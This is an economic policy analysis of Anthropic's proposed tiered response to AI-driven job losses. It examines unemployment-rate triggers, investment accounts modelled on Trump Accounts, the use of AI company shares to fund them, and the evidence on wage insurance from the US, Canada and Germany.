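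### Unemployment as the trigger

Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people widely understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it "directly captures labor market health". The Bureau of Labor Statistics also hardly revises it, while counts of jobs change much more after publication. When the November figures came out, the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

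Anthropic recognizes that people may keep their jobs while pay, security and the quality of the work get worse, so it asks governments to watch four other signals: labor force participation, underemployment (for example, part-time work by people who want full-time jobs), wages, and labor's share of national income. But it sets no level for any of them and does not explain how they would change the response. If unemployment were 4.5% and pay were falling fast, a government could not tell from the framework whether to move to Tier 2.

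Korinek and colleagues show how much this matters by varying only how quickly pay adjusts in their extreme scenario. If pay in cognitive occupations adjusts immediately, it ends up 42% lower than it would have been without AI, and overall unemployment is 3.1%. If pay adjusts very slowly, it ends up about 3% higher than without AI, and unemployment reaches 15.2%. A trigger set at 10% unemployment would be met in the second case but not in the first, even though many office workers in the first would have lost two-fifths of their expected pay.

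The substantial scenario would not set off the trigger either. Unemployment reaches 4.6%, below the level that Anthropic uses for its baseline. Yet the labor share falls by about four percentage points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Americans expect roughly this future. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median unemployment rate was again 4.6%.

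### When people stop looking for work

The unemployment rate can also miss people who have lost their jobs altogether. Suppose the labor force is 170 million and 5% of it, or 8.5 million people, are unemployed. Then 5 million more people lose their jobs. If a share *s* of them stop looking for work, the new rate is

unemployment rate = (8.5 + (1 − *s*) × 5) ÷ (170 − *s* × 5)

The last column of the table assumes that participation starts at 61.8%, the rate in November 2026.

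| Of the 5 million who lose their jobs | Unemployed | Labor force | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep looking | 13.5 million | 170 million | 7.9% | 61.8% |
| Half keep looking | 11 million | 167.5 million | 6.6% | 60.9% |
| None keep looking | 8.5 million | 165 million | 5.2% | 60.0% |

The number of jobs lost is the same in every row. Unemployment would reach 10% after 8.5 million people lost their jobs if all of them kept looking for work, but only after about 15.5 million did if half of them gave up. The trigger would therefore respond later if more people stopped looking.

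A milder version of this has already happened. In June 2026 unemployment dipped to 4.2%, mostly because 507,000 people stopped looking for work, according to the Miami Herald. It happened again in November, when the rate fell to 4.0% as the labor force shrank, and analysts disagreed about what that meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But employers who are short of workers usually have to raise pay, and hourly wages had grown by only 3% over the year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices. Wages, one of Anthropic's secondary signals, suggest a weaker labor market than the unemployment rate does.

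The same problem affects the 11.9% unemployment rate in the extreme scenario. The model assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work, although Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that many workers have historically left and re-entered the labor force when occupations changed. If half of the additional unemployed people in that scenario stopped looking, the official rate would be about 8.2%. The country could then go through the most severe disruption Anthropic's economists have modeled without reaching the threshold for Tier 2.

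The share of all adults who have a job would avoid this problem. In the example, it falls from 58.7% to 56.9% whether or not people keep looking for work. This share also falls as the population ages, so a government would do better to track it among people aged 25 to 54, with a separate figure for those in their early twenties. Anthropic does not include the measure among its signals.

### Hiring and participation as earlier signals

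The Windfall Trust's case for watching hiring and participation fits the payroll evidence on young workers. Watching hiring would also shift the focus of policy away from measures such as retention tax credits, which protect people who already have jobs.

The newsletter calls the unemployment rate a "lagged lower bound" on the number of people affected, since it misses those who leave the labor force, never enter it or work fewer hours than they want. But the rate is a lower bound only for joblessness in general. It also counts people who lost work for reasons unrelated to AI, so it can overstate AI displacement as well as understate it.

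A trigger based on hiring would give an earlier warning but also more false alarms. US employers have been hiring less since 2022, for reasons economists still dispute, so such a trigger might already have gone off while unemployment was near 4%. Participation has a similar weakness because it falls when more people retire. A drop in either measure is not a good reason on its own to start paying out billions of dollars, but it could trigger cheaper steps, such as an investigation by the government unit that Anthropic proposes, or tests of whether state benefit systems could cope with a surge in claims. Anthropic already wants that unit to flag early signals, though it does not specify which ones.

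### The thresholds

Tier 1 does not really need a trigger, because Anthropic describes it as the baseline economy and wants capital accounts to start before any disruption is visible. Unemployment of 4.0% is therefore no reason to wait. Only the moves to Tier 2 and Tier 3 depend on a threshold.

For Tier 2, Anthropic gives an unemployment level of about 10% but no period over which to measure it. Under a monthly rule, the government would have acted in April 2020. Under a rule that required an annual average of 10%, it would not have acted during the pandemic, when the average was about 8%, or after the 2008 financial crisis, when the average peaked slightly below 10%.

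An unemployment rate of 10% is also a late trigger for measures that take time to set up. The government could instead act on the size of the increase. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule that signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Starting from 4%, that would give a warning at about 4.5%. A slow rise over many years could still fail to trigger the rule, so using both kinds of rule would be best.

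Only some measures depend on what caused the unemployment. The unemployment rate has reached 10% several times for reasons unrelated to AI. Longer benefits do not require proof that AI was responsible, because people who lose their jobs need income whatever the reason. Slowing the adoption of AI does require that proof, because it would do little good in a recession that began with a banking crisis.

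The threshold for Tier 3 is even less clear, because the historical peak depends on the data series. It could be the monthly peak of April 2020, the estimate of about 25% for 1933, or the highest annual average since the Second World War, which is just under 10%. By the last measure, Tier 3 would begin where Tier 2 does. Press reports such as Gizmodo's give 25%, but this is an inference, since the framework contains no such figure. Anthropic's description of Tier 3 suggests another reading, as it refers to unemployment "never before sustained alongside an economy generating record output". On that reading, 12% for several years during a boom might qualify, while a brief jump to 15% in a recession would not.

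The difference matters because Anthropic specifies nothing between 10% and the peak, and its own extreme scenario falls into this gap. The scenario's 11.9% unemployment rate would call for Tier 2, where support is mostly temporary, but the rest of it looks like Tier 3. GDP is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, total labor income is almost unchanged, and owners of capital receive nearly all the gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together. Under the framework as written, the government could face that bill while the taxes that might pay for it were still reserved for a higher tier. A trigger that combined unemployment with labor's share of income would fit this case better.

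### Telling a temporary shock from a lasting one

The right response also depends on how long the disruption will last, which the unemployment rate cannot show. Output provides a first clue, because production falls along with employment in an ordinary recession but can keep growing if AI is replacing workers. If a recession hit while firms were adopting AI, however, the two effects would be hard to separate. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect to learn in the next year or two which path the economy is on, but warn that other shocks could obscure the early signs.

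Present data cannot show how severe the disruption will be. All three of Anthropic's scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The small effects so far are consistent both with AI mattering little and with a major transformation that has just begun.

Even clear evidence that AI was replacing workers would not show that the job losses were permanent. In the extreme scenario, pay outside the cognitive occupations is about 34% higher than it would have been without AI, so displaced workers have good jobs to move to if they can get them. The transition is long and painful, but it is not the general collapse in demand for human labor that Anthropic calls an enduring restructuring. Such a collapse would probably require machines to take over physical work as well, and the model excludes rapid progress in robotics and stops in 2030.

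The time displaced workers take to find a job in a different occupation would be a more direct signal. If it stays roughly constant as displacement grows, other parts of the economy are absorbing these workers. If it keeps getting longer even as output rises, temporary support is unlikely to be enough. The median respondent in Anthropic's survey expected this kind of move to take about eight months in 2030, compared with about three months for a normal job search today.

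A wrong diagnosis could do damage, because some measures for a short shock could make a lasting restructuring worse by tying income more closely to employment. Anthropic promised to flag such measures but doesn't do so in any of the three tiers. The closest it comes is advising in Tier 3 that, as benefit extensions lengthen, payments should converge on a common floor and stop following former wages. Anthropic also cautions that retention tax credits can prop up unproductive firms, but that would be a problem in a short shock too.

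Readers can apply Anthropic's criterion to a measure by asking whether it helps only people who have a job. Retention credits help only those people, so they are as clear a candidate for withdrawal as wage insurance. Unemployment insurance is less clear because it pays people without work but usually bases the amount on their past earnings. Capital accounts are not candidates for withdrawal under this criterion, because people keep the money whether or not they have a job.

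If the government treats a lasting change as temporary, benefits run out while jobs are still scarce, and subsidies keep people in disappearing occupations. If it treats a temporary change as lasting, it creates permanent programs and taxes for a problem that would have passed. It could reduce both risks by ending each measure when certain conditions are met instead of on a set date. For example, extended benefits could continue while displaced workers were taking unusually long to find jobs, and retention credits could lapse if the occupations they protected kept shrinking after the rest of the economy had recovered.

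## Giving people investment accounts before jobs are lost

Anthropic's main proposal for Tier 1 is for the government to open investment accounts while jobs are still plentiful, so that people own some capital before AI reduces the value of their labor. Anthropic calls the accounts "pre-distributive" because they spread ownership in advance instead of redistributing income afterwards through taxes and benefits. They would build on a federal program for children that began on July 4, 2026.

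### Trump Accounts in December 2026

Congress created Trump Accounts in the tax and spending law of July 2025. Each account belongs to a child and is a type of individual retirement account (IRA), a savings account with tax advantages. Any child with a Social Security number can have one if it is opened before the year the child turns 18. US citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can also get a one-time $1,000 payment from the government. The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025) sets out the other main rules.

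| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Contributions | Up to $5,000 a year from family, friends and employers together, with at most $2,500 of it from an employer; no annual limit on money from governments and charities |
| Investments | Funds that track a broad index of US companies, use no borrowed money and charge at most 0.1% a year |
| Withdrawals before the year the child turns 18 | None, with a few exceptions such as the child's death |
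| Withdrawals after that | Ordinary IRA rules: income tax, and usually an extra 10% tax before age 59½, with exceptions such as college costs and a first home |

At first, parents had to apply for the accounts. Before July 30, the Treasury had processed about 5.6 million applications, though roughly 73.4 million children were eligible, and officials estimated that enrollment would stall near 50% if parents had to apply, according to *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026). So around October 1 the Treasury opened accounts for the more than 60 million children who had none. A parent still has to claim the account before relatives or employers can contribute. The parent must also file for the $1,000, because the Treasury can't make that choice for a family.

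Nearly every American child therefore has an account, but most are empty. About 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received the $1,000 by early December, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). More than 27 million of the nearly 70 million accounts held money, a little over $9 billion in all, or about $330 per funded account. The $1,000 payments made up about $1.7 billion of this, and family and friends had added more than $1 billion. Most of the rest probably came from the computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife Susan, who pledged $250 for each of 25 million children.

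Dell wrote in late November that over 90% of that gift was still unclaimed. *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly* (Primack, 2026) gives three reasons: many parents have not heard of the accounts, many dislike the president whose name is on them, and signing up takes a lot of clicks, photographs and personal details. A September survey cited by EconoTimes found that 55% of eligible parents knew about the accounts and 5% had opened one. Claims may rise in the coming tax season, when most of the big tax-filing services will offer the option.

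### The three changes Anthropic wants

Anthropic's first proposed change would extend the accounts to young adults entering the workforce and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and later to all working-age adults. Anthropic does not say how much the government should deposit. It also wants to make the accounts permanent. The accounts already are permanent, but the $1,000 for newborns ends with children born in 2028 unless Congress renews it.

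Second, people could take money out for retraining, moving, professional credentials and other costs of changing jobs. Under the current rules, an adult who used the money to move for a job would normally owe income tax and the extra 10%. Money used for college is exempt from the extra 10%, but the seed and all the growth would still be taxed as income.

The third change is to let shares in AI companies help fund the accounts. When Anthropic presented the plan in June, it wrote that the existing accounts could hold only index funds, "not a stake in AI companies". That was a little misleading even then, since a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, owns part of Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. In September the Treasury began to allow gifts of individual stocks, so a version of this change is already under way.

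### What a deposit would be worth when someone loses a job

A deposit that earns a return *r* each year is worth deposit × (1 + *r*)ⁿ after *n* years. The table assumes a return of 5% after inflation, which is reasonable for shares over the long run but far from guaranteed over five years. The last column shows the deposit needed to replace six months of median pay. The median full-time US worker earns roughly $1,200 a week, so six months' pay is about $31,200.

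| Years invested | Value of $1,000 | Deposit needed to reach $31,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1,280 | $24,400 |
| 10 | $1,630 | $19,200 |
| 18 | $2,410 | $13,000 |
| 40 | $7,040 | $4,400 |

A $1,000 deposit would replace about one week of median pay after five years and about two weeks after 18 years. Even at a 10% annual return, twice the assumed rate, reaching $31,200 in five years would still require a deposit of about $19,400. A $1,000 deposit would have to almost double every year to reach that amount.

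Anthropic concedes that the accounts do "not cushion near-term displacement" and says income support must accompany them. On these figures, the accounts would fall far short of covering lost wages. Unemployment insurance would lower the target, but covering the half of the wage it doesn't replace would still take a deposit of about $12,200 five years in advance.

Larger deposits are possible in principle, but giving $24,400 to each of the about 170 million people in the labor force would cost $4.1 trillion, compared with $170 billion for $1,000 each. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose shares have become the largest pledge to Trump Accounts, was worth about $1.7 trillion in late November, less than half the cost of the larger deposits.

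The existing program also reaches the wrong age group for any disruption in the next few years. Hiring has weakened among 22- to 25-year-olds, who are too old for a Trump Account. The first children to qualify for the $1,000 were born in 2025 and will turn 22 in 2047. Anthropic is right to give priority to young adults, but an account opened for them in 2027 would have little time to grow before 2030, the last year of Amodei's forecast. Nearly all the benefit would have to come from the deposit itself.

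The government's calculator shows the $1,000 seed growing to $243,000 by age 55, but Tronco (2026), in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*, notes that this assumes the S&P 500 will return more than 10% a year for 55 years. The figure also ignores inflation. If returns averaged 5% a year after inflation, the seed would grow to about $14,600 in today's money, a useful sum for someone in late middle age but about a seventeenth of the calculator's figure.

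### Evidence from earlier accounts

The best test of seeded accounts is SEED for Oklahoma Kids, a randomized trial that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis began with the state in 2007. They drew a sample of newborns from birth records and assigned 1,358 to receive an account and 1,346 to a comparison group. Children in the first group automatically got $1,000 each in Oklahoma's college savings plan. Their families also had financial incentives to open a second account and save in it.

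Almost every family accepted the automatic deposit. The incentives to save had much less effect. Over the first few years, roughly one family in six opened its own account, and fewer than one in ten put in its own money. The Trump Accounts show the same pattern, as does Maine's Alfond Grant, which gives newborns money for college and enrolled only about 40% of children while parents had to opt in. A program for adults should therefore make its deposit without requiring an application. The government already has the wage and tax records to do this for most workers.

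In *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2014, Jin Huang and colleagues reported that in the Oklahoma experiment, children from low-income families who had accounts showed somewhat fewer social and emotional difficulties at about age four, according to their mothers. Across the whole sample, weighted to represent the state, the difference was not statistically significant. Nobody could have spent the money by then, so any benefit presumably came from parents' expectations about the future. We can't infer much from this about whether an account helps a 40-year-old who has just lost a job. The children turned 18 only in 2025, so it is too early to know much about the effect on their education or earnings.

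Some states have tried larger deposits for poorer children, known as baby bonds. Connecticut has invested $3,200 for each child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Families can't add money. Between the ages of 18 and 30, recipients who live in the state can use the fund for education, a home, a business or retirement. Connecticut projects that each fund will be worth between $11,000 and $24,000, depending on when the recipient claims it, which implies growth of about 7% a year before inflation. If it grew 5% a year after inflation, it would be worth $7,700 at age 18, or about six weeks of median pay. The oldest recipients are three, so there are no results yet. But the program does show that a government can give more to poorer children without relying on their parents to save.

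### Who gains when families can add money

Suppose two children each receive the $1,000 seed, and one family also contributes the maximum of $5,000 at the end of every year for 18 years. If the accounts grow 5% a year after inflation, the first child ends up with about $2,400 and the second with about $143,000, of which the family contributed $90,000. Few families can save that much, and those that can are already the best protected against losing a job.

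Employer contributions have a similar bias. More than 70 companies have agreed to pay into accounts for their employees' children, according to Tronco, but a child whose parent is unemployed or self-employed will get nothing this way. If Anthropic extended the same design to adults, the people with the least secure work would tend to have the smallest balances. Larger public deposits for people on low incomes could limit this, as could matching what they save. The Oklahoma trial suggests that larger deposits would work better, since its savings incentives had little effect.

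Charitable gifts partly offset the bias. The Dells limited theirs to children aged 10 and under in ZIP codes where the median household income is below $150,000, which excludes only wealthy areas. But the gift is $250 a child, which grows to about $320 after five years, too little to make up for years of family contributions.

### Index funds or shares in AI companies

The best argument for AI shares is that they could hedge against lost wages. If AI companies become extremely profitable by replacing workers, their shares should rise as wages fall, and a displaced worker who owned some would recover part of the loss. A broad index fund would protect workers less, because it also holds companies that gain little from AI.

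The hedge could fail in several ways. Competition might drive down the price of AI, so that the gains go to the companies that use it or to their customers. Today's leading developer might not lead in ten years. AI shares could also collapse if investors have expected too much, and the collapse could cause a recession in which people lose their jobs and savings together. Even a broad index fund doesn't remove that risk. The S&P 500 lost more than half its value between October 2007 and March 2009, while unemployment was climbing toward 10%.

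The SpaceX gift shows the risk of tying an account to one company's shares. On November 25, SpaceX said it would put one new share into every active Trump Account, and Musk promised to add a second from his own holdings. Together, the two shares were worth about $255 per child, according to *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026). SpaceX's share price had fallen 13%, from $146.03 on October 16 to $127.44 on the day of the announcement.

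Families can't do much about that risk. They can't refuse donated shares, and they generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first (Almazora, 2026, *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test*). Bad financial results are not grounds for an early sale. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that families have no choice over the asset or the holding period. One reply is that the shares are free, so a family with a risky $255 is better off than one with nothing. That reply is much less convincing if AI shares replace public deposits or become most of a displaced worker's savings.

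A five-year lock would also defeat Anthropic's second change. A worker who received shares in 2027 and lost a job in 2029 could not sell them to pay for a course. The Treasury accepted the lock partly because it attracts donors, who hope that families will feel they have "a stake in the fate of the corporation". That hope is a reason for caution when the donor is an AI company, because millions of families who owned its shares would have a financial reason to oppose taxes or safety rules that would lower the share price, including some that Anthropic proposes. Windfall Trust views this incentive more favorably and thinks the accounts would let the median voter benefit from AI as a stakeholder.

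The present rules limit the use of AI shares in these accounts. An index fund made up only of AI companies would not qualify, because the statute rules out any "industry or sector-specific index", according to the Federal Register. The Treasury Department's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) stated in July that donated stock must come from a publicly traded company. The permission for single stocks may not last. Jane Ditelberg of Northern Trust, whom Almazora cites, sees room for a legal challenge, since a court might treat a requirement to hold the stock as the kind of investment decision that the law restricts to index funds.

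Private AI companies are harder to include. Their shares have no daily market price, and the price in the latest funding round may reflect special rights that ordinary shareholders don't get. If the Treasury overvalued the shares, the company would get credit for a larger gift than it had made. Account holders might also find no buyer when they needed cash. A publicly owned fund could avoid pricing and trading private shares in millions of separate accounts by holding them on everyone's behalf and paying dividends. Anthropic is setting up a public benefit fund with its own shares, but in October it would not say whether the shares would go directly to Americans, according to Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026), in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*.

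Someone also has to pay for each gift. SpaceX's existing shareholders pay for its new shares, which reduce their ownership by about 0.5%. *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* (Lake, 2026) describes how wealthy people who give listed stock through a private foundation can generally deduct its full market value and avoid capital gains tax. Taxpayers then cover part of the donation.

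Companies could fund the accounts by giving AI shares to a trustee, who would gradually sell them and buy broad index funds for all account holders. People would lose some of their hedge against AI job losses, but they would no longer depend on one company's success and could withdraw money when they needed it. Anthropic's wording allows this because it proposes AI equity as a source of funding. Index funds would be the better default, with AI shares as an optional extra.

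### Whom to cover first and when to let people withdraw

Anthropic's goal is universal coverage, with priority at the start for workers exposed to AI. Depositing $24,400 each for the most exposed quarter of the labor force would cost about $1 trillion, a quarter of the cost of covering the whole labor force. But the government would have to choose a measure of exposure, and the measures disagree. Computer programming is the most exposed occupation by observed use of Claude, and it pays well above the median. A ranking of occupations would also miss graduates looking for a first job.

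Age is a simpler criterion because the government would not have to predict which occupations AI will affect. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, so giving each of them $1,000 would cost roughly $4 billion a year. The government could give more to people from low-income families, as Connecticut does. Charities cannot target exposed workers' children instead, because the September rules let donors select recipients only by birth year and location, in groups of at least 5,000.

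Early withdrawals give money less time to grow. A person who takes out the whole $1,280 after five years gives up the $2,410 it would have become after 18. If the money pays for a course, the withdrawal breaks even when the course raises the person's earnings by about $136 a year for the next 13 years, and any larger raise makes the course the better choice. The loss is serious only when the course doesn't lead to better pay, as has often happened with government retraining.

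The harder problem is deciding which withdrawals to allow. If people can withdraw money only for training and moving costs, a laid-off worker might be able to pay for a course but not for rent while taking it. If they can withdraw it for anything, they may empty their accounts before AI has affected their work. The government could allow withdrawals for any purpose once a person qualifies for unemployment insurance, since state agencies already check eligibility. New graduates and the self-employed usually don't qualify, so the government would need another test for them, such as a large fall in income from one tax year to the next.

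### Would insurance do the job better?

Even with all these design fixes, a skeptic could think the accounts a poor use of public money, because most people who receive a deposit will not lose their jobs. Suppose one worker in ten does within five years. Giving every worker $24,400 now, to grow to $31,200 by then, costs ten times as much as putting $24,400 per expected job loss into a shared fund that pays only displaced workers. Insurance is a far cheaper way to protect people against job loss than individual saving because it pools the risk.

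One reply is that unemployment insurance leaves out many workers, while people keep their accounts however they lose work. But the government could also reach those workers by widening eligibility for benefits, which would cost less than giving everyone an account.

A better defense of the accounts is that they would give people some of the income from capital. If AI moves a large part of national income from workers to owners of capital, even people who keep their jobs may fall behind, and unemployment insurance would pay them nothing. But the accounts would have to be large to make up for the lost pay. In the extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists, cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they otherwise would, a loss of about $7,200 a year for someone who would have earned $62,400. Replacing that income with a 5% return takes about $143,000 of capital, roughly what a child would have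 after 18 years of maximum family contributions. A boom in AI profits might raise returns and reduce that figure, but a $1,000 seed would still produce only a small part of the lost income.

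## Insuring displaced workers against lower pay

Unemployment insurance stops when a worker takes a new job, even if it pays much less than the old one. According to *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* (Parsons, 2023), lower pay in the next job usually accounts for most of what long-serving workers lose when they are displaced, and it can last for years. Wage insurance, which Anthropic proposes in Tier 1, makes up part of the difference between the old and new pay for a limited time.

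No private market for wage insurance exists. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, suggest that workers know better than insurers how safe their jobs are, so those who expected to need a policy would be the most likely to buy one.

### Why it might shorten unemployment

Suppose the government pays half the gap between the old wage *w₀* and the new wage *w*. Income in the new job is then

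*w* + ½(*w₀* − *w*) = ½(*w₀* + *w*)

For someone who has lost an $80,000 job, a $60,000 offer is worth $70,000 a year while the payments last. That gives the worker more reason to look hard for offers and to accept this one, which should shorten the search.

Returning to work sooner could also protect workers' pay, because employers tend to offer less to people who have been unemployed longer. A worker who accepts a lower-paid job early may end up earning as much as one who waits for a better offer. But the subsidy could draw people into poor jobs and leave them stuck there when the payments end.

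Severance pay, which Parsons calls by far the most common insurance against wage loss, avoids that risk. The worker gets a fixed sum whatever the next job pays, so severance doesn't reward taking a worse one. But some of the money goes to people who quickly find equally good work.

### The old US program and an $80,000 worker

The US precedent was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which helped workers who lost their jobs because of imports or production moving abroad. It mainly offered retraining and up to three years of unemployment payments during the training. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, without having to train. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. Workers qualified only if their new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. More than 30,000 people received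 payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each.

TAA's authorization lapsed in 2022, and the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers. Even if Congress renewed it, covering people displaced by AI would require a new law, since TAA covered only losses caused by trade. Investigators had to use considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and they rejected about four in ten petitions. A program limited to AI displacement would also have the problem of separating causes. Anthropic describes covering displaced workers in general, which avoids this problem.

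Amodei describes a more generous form of wage insurance than the old program. In a footnote to his essay, he writes that it pays workers "the difference between their new and old salaries", and he mentions no cap. The table compares the two versions for a worker over 50 who used to earn $80,000. Amodei gives no time limit, so the last column assumes two years.

| New salary | Pay lost over two years | Payment under the old US rules | Half the gap, no limits | The whole gap |
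|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| $50,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| $60,000 | $40,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| $70,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The worker whose pay falls from $80,000 to $60,000 would have received nothing from the old program, because the new job pays more than the program's $50,000 limit. That limit is now below the median full-time wage of about $62,400, so a program for office workers would need a higher one. If the old program had no earnings limit but kept its $10,000 cap on payments, it would replace a quarter of the worker's two-year loss.

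If the insurance paid the whole gap, the worker's income would be $80,000 in any of the four jobs. The worker would have no immediate reason to prefer the job at $70,000 to the one at $40,000, or to ask for a raise. An employer who knew this could offer less and leave the government to make up the rest. Amodei may have meant only to outline the idea, and the cap in Anthropic's framework would limit the problem. But a rate of about half is a better design, because the worker keeps about half of every extra dollar of pay.

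### The US evidence

Hyman and colleagues measured the effect of wage insurance by comparing workers laid off just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age to qualify. The two groups should otherwise be alike. The data came from TAA petitions linked to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers, most of whom lost their jobs between 2009 and 2013.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. The researchers therefore looked at workers whose TAA petitions had failed, who faced the same disability rules but had no wage insurance. Two years after the layoff, employment among workers with approved petitions was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the age limit than just below it. Among those with rejected petitions, it was 7.7 points lower. The estimated effect is the difference, about 16.5 points, so nearly half of it depends on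 the assumption that disability benefits affect both groups equally. A check at age 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance does not change, supports that assumption.

Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect disappeared by the fourth. Eligible workers found their first new job about three months sooner. Over four years, they earned $18,260 more, not counting the subsidy, than similar ineligible workers, who earned $68,630. Their first new job paid no less, and their employers were no worse as far as the data could show.

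The program also more than paid for itself. The government gained about $10,800 per eligible worker from lower unemployment payments and higher tax revenue, while spending roughly $3,000 on the subsidy and about $150 on administration.

Slightly over half of that gain came from savings on unemployment payments, which TAA participants could receive for far longer than the usual 26 weeks. Under ordinary rules, many workers would already have used up their benefits, so getting them back to work sooner would save the government less. The extra tax revenue alone would still cover the cost, but by a much smaller margin. Hyman and colleagues simulated a shorter benefit period and found that wage insurance would shorten unemployment almost as much, but this finding doesn't address the lost savings.

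The effect is large enough to warrant some caution. In an earlier survey, only about 53% of eligible workers knew about wage insurance. If awareness was similar in this sample and only workers who knew about the program changed their behavior, those workers gained about $34,000 each, half of what ineligible workers earned in four years. The researchers' model of job search predicts that wage insurance shortens unemployment by only about half as much as they measured, although the prediction is within the margin of error. They also focused on groups likely to use the program, and the earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000 when they varied that restriction.

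The earlier *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) also found higher employment in the short run, but suggested that TAA's retraining might help earnings as much in the long run. Its comparison of broader age groups probably understates the benefit of wage insurance, because older workers do worse after a layoff anyway.

### Why Canada and Germany found less

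Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence from Canada and Germany is "less encouraging". It cites Howard Bloom and colleagues (2001) on Canada's Earnings Supplement Project and Martin Brussig and colleagues (2006) on Germany's Entgeltsicherung ("pay protection"). Hyman and colleagues summarize both.

| | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | Workers aged 50 or over who lost jobs to trade | Displaced workers in five cities | Displaced workers aged 50 or over |
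| Share of the pay gap covered | 50% for two years | 75% for two years | 50% in the first year, 30% in the second |
| Main hurdle | New job could pay at most $50,000 | Full-time job within 26 weeks | Application before starting the new job |
| Method | Comparison around the age limit | Randomized trial | Comparison of eligible and ineligible workers over time |
| Effect on employment | Up 8 to 17 points in the first two years | Modest | Minimal |

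The conditions explain the difference better than generosity does, since Canada covered the largest share of the lost pay. Many Canadians who wanted the supplement could not find suitable full-time work in time. In the US sample, over 30% of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks, so Canada's deadline would have excluded them. The US program also had a 26-week deadline during its pilot phase, before 2009, and few people received payments then.

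In Germany, workers had to get approval before they started the job, and approval was hard to get for jobs without a collective wage agreement. Job centers also did little to promote programs for older workers. When researchers later told some German workers about the program in an experiment, more of them knew about it but hardly any more used it, which suggests that lack of awareness was not the main obstacle.

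These comparisons support simple rules, no deadline for finding work, and payments that start without advance approval. They don't prove that the US result would hold elsewhere. A randomized trial is normally stronger evidence than a comparison of people on either side of an age limit, but this trial was small and few participants used the supplement.

Another Canadian experiment, which Anthropic does not cite, was more successful. The Self-Sufficiency Project offered welfare recipients half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. It raised employment and earnings about as much as the US program did, and paid for itself.

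### Would it work for young office workers?

The US estimates are for people displaced at about 50. Workers with approved petitions had spent an average of seven years with their last employer, and only 17% had a college degree. The effects did not differ significantly by education, sex or race, which gives some reason to think they would be similar for office workers. But because the study relied on an age limit, it can't show how a 25-year-old would respond.

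A young worker has more to lose from a bad job match. Someone of 50 who takes a lower-paid job may have 15 years left to work, while a junior analyst who leaves the field for a subsidized shop job could lose decades of pay rises. But the young also have longer to benefit from learning a new trade, so the subsidy might encourage them to change fields. Amodei expects this effect, writing that wage insurance would help people start on "a new career ladder". The US evidence does not support this for older workers. Within three years, about 63% of the ineligible workers with new jobs had moved to a different industry, and eligibility made no significant difference to that share.

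A more basic problem is that the payroll evidence points to weaker hiring of young people rather than layoffs, and a graduate who never got a first job has no former wage to compare with a new one. The Self-Sufficiency Project used a fixed benchmark instead, and the government could do the same, perhaps with the usual starting pay for graduates. But wage insurance would then be more like a general subsidy for low-paid graduates, and many people who had lost nothing to AI would qualify.

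### Litan's plan and the cost of a national program

Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s. A Brookings (2016) release described an earlier version of his proposal as a potentially bipartisan way to keep laid-off workers in the labor force, with payments tied to how much income they had lost. In 2026 he published a plan with cost estimates, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

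Whether a national program is affordable depends mostly on the cap on payments and how fast workers are displaced. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million US workers over ten years, or 1.5 million a year. If all of them found lower-paid jobs and received TAA's average payment of $5,600, the program would cost about $8 billion a year before any savings. Paying each of them the old maximum of $10,000 would cost $15 billion. Covering a full pay gap of $20,000 a year for two years would cost $60 billion. If the same 15 million lost their jobs within three years, each figure would more than triple during those years. The actual cost would be lower because some people would find equally good jobs and others would find none, but a program open to workers displaced for any reason would cost more.

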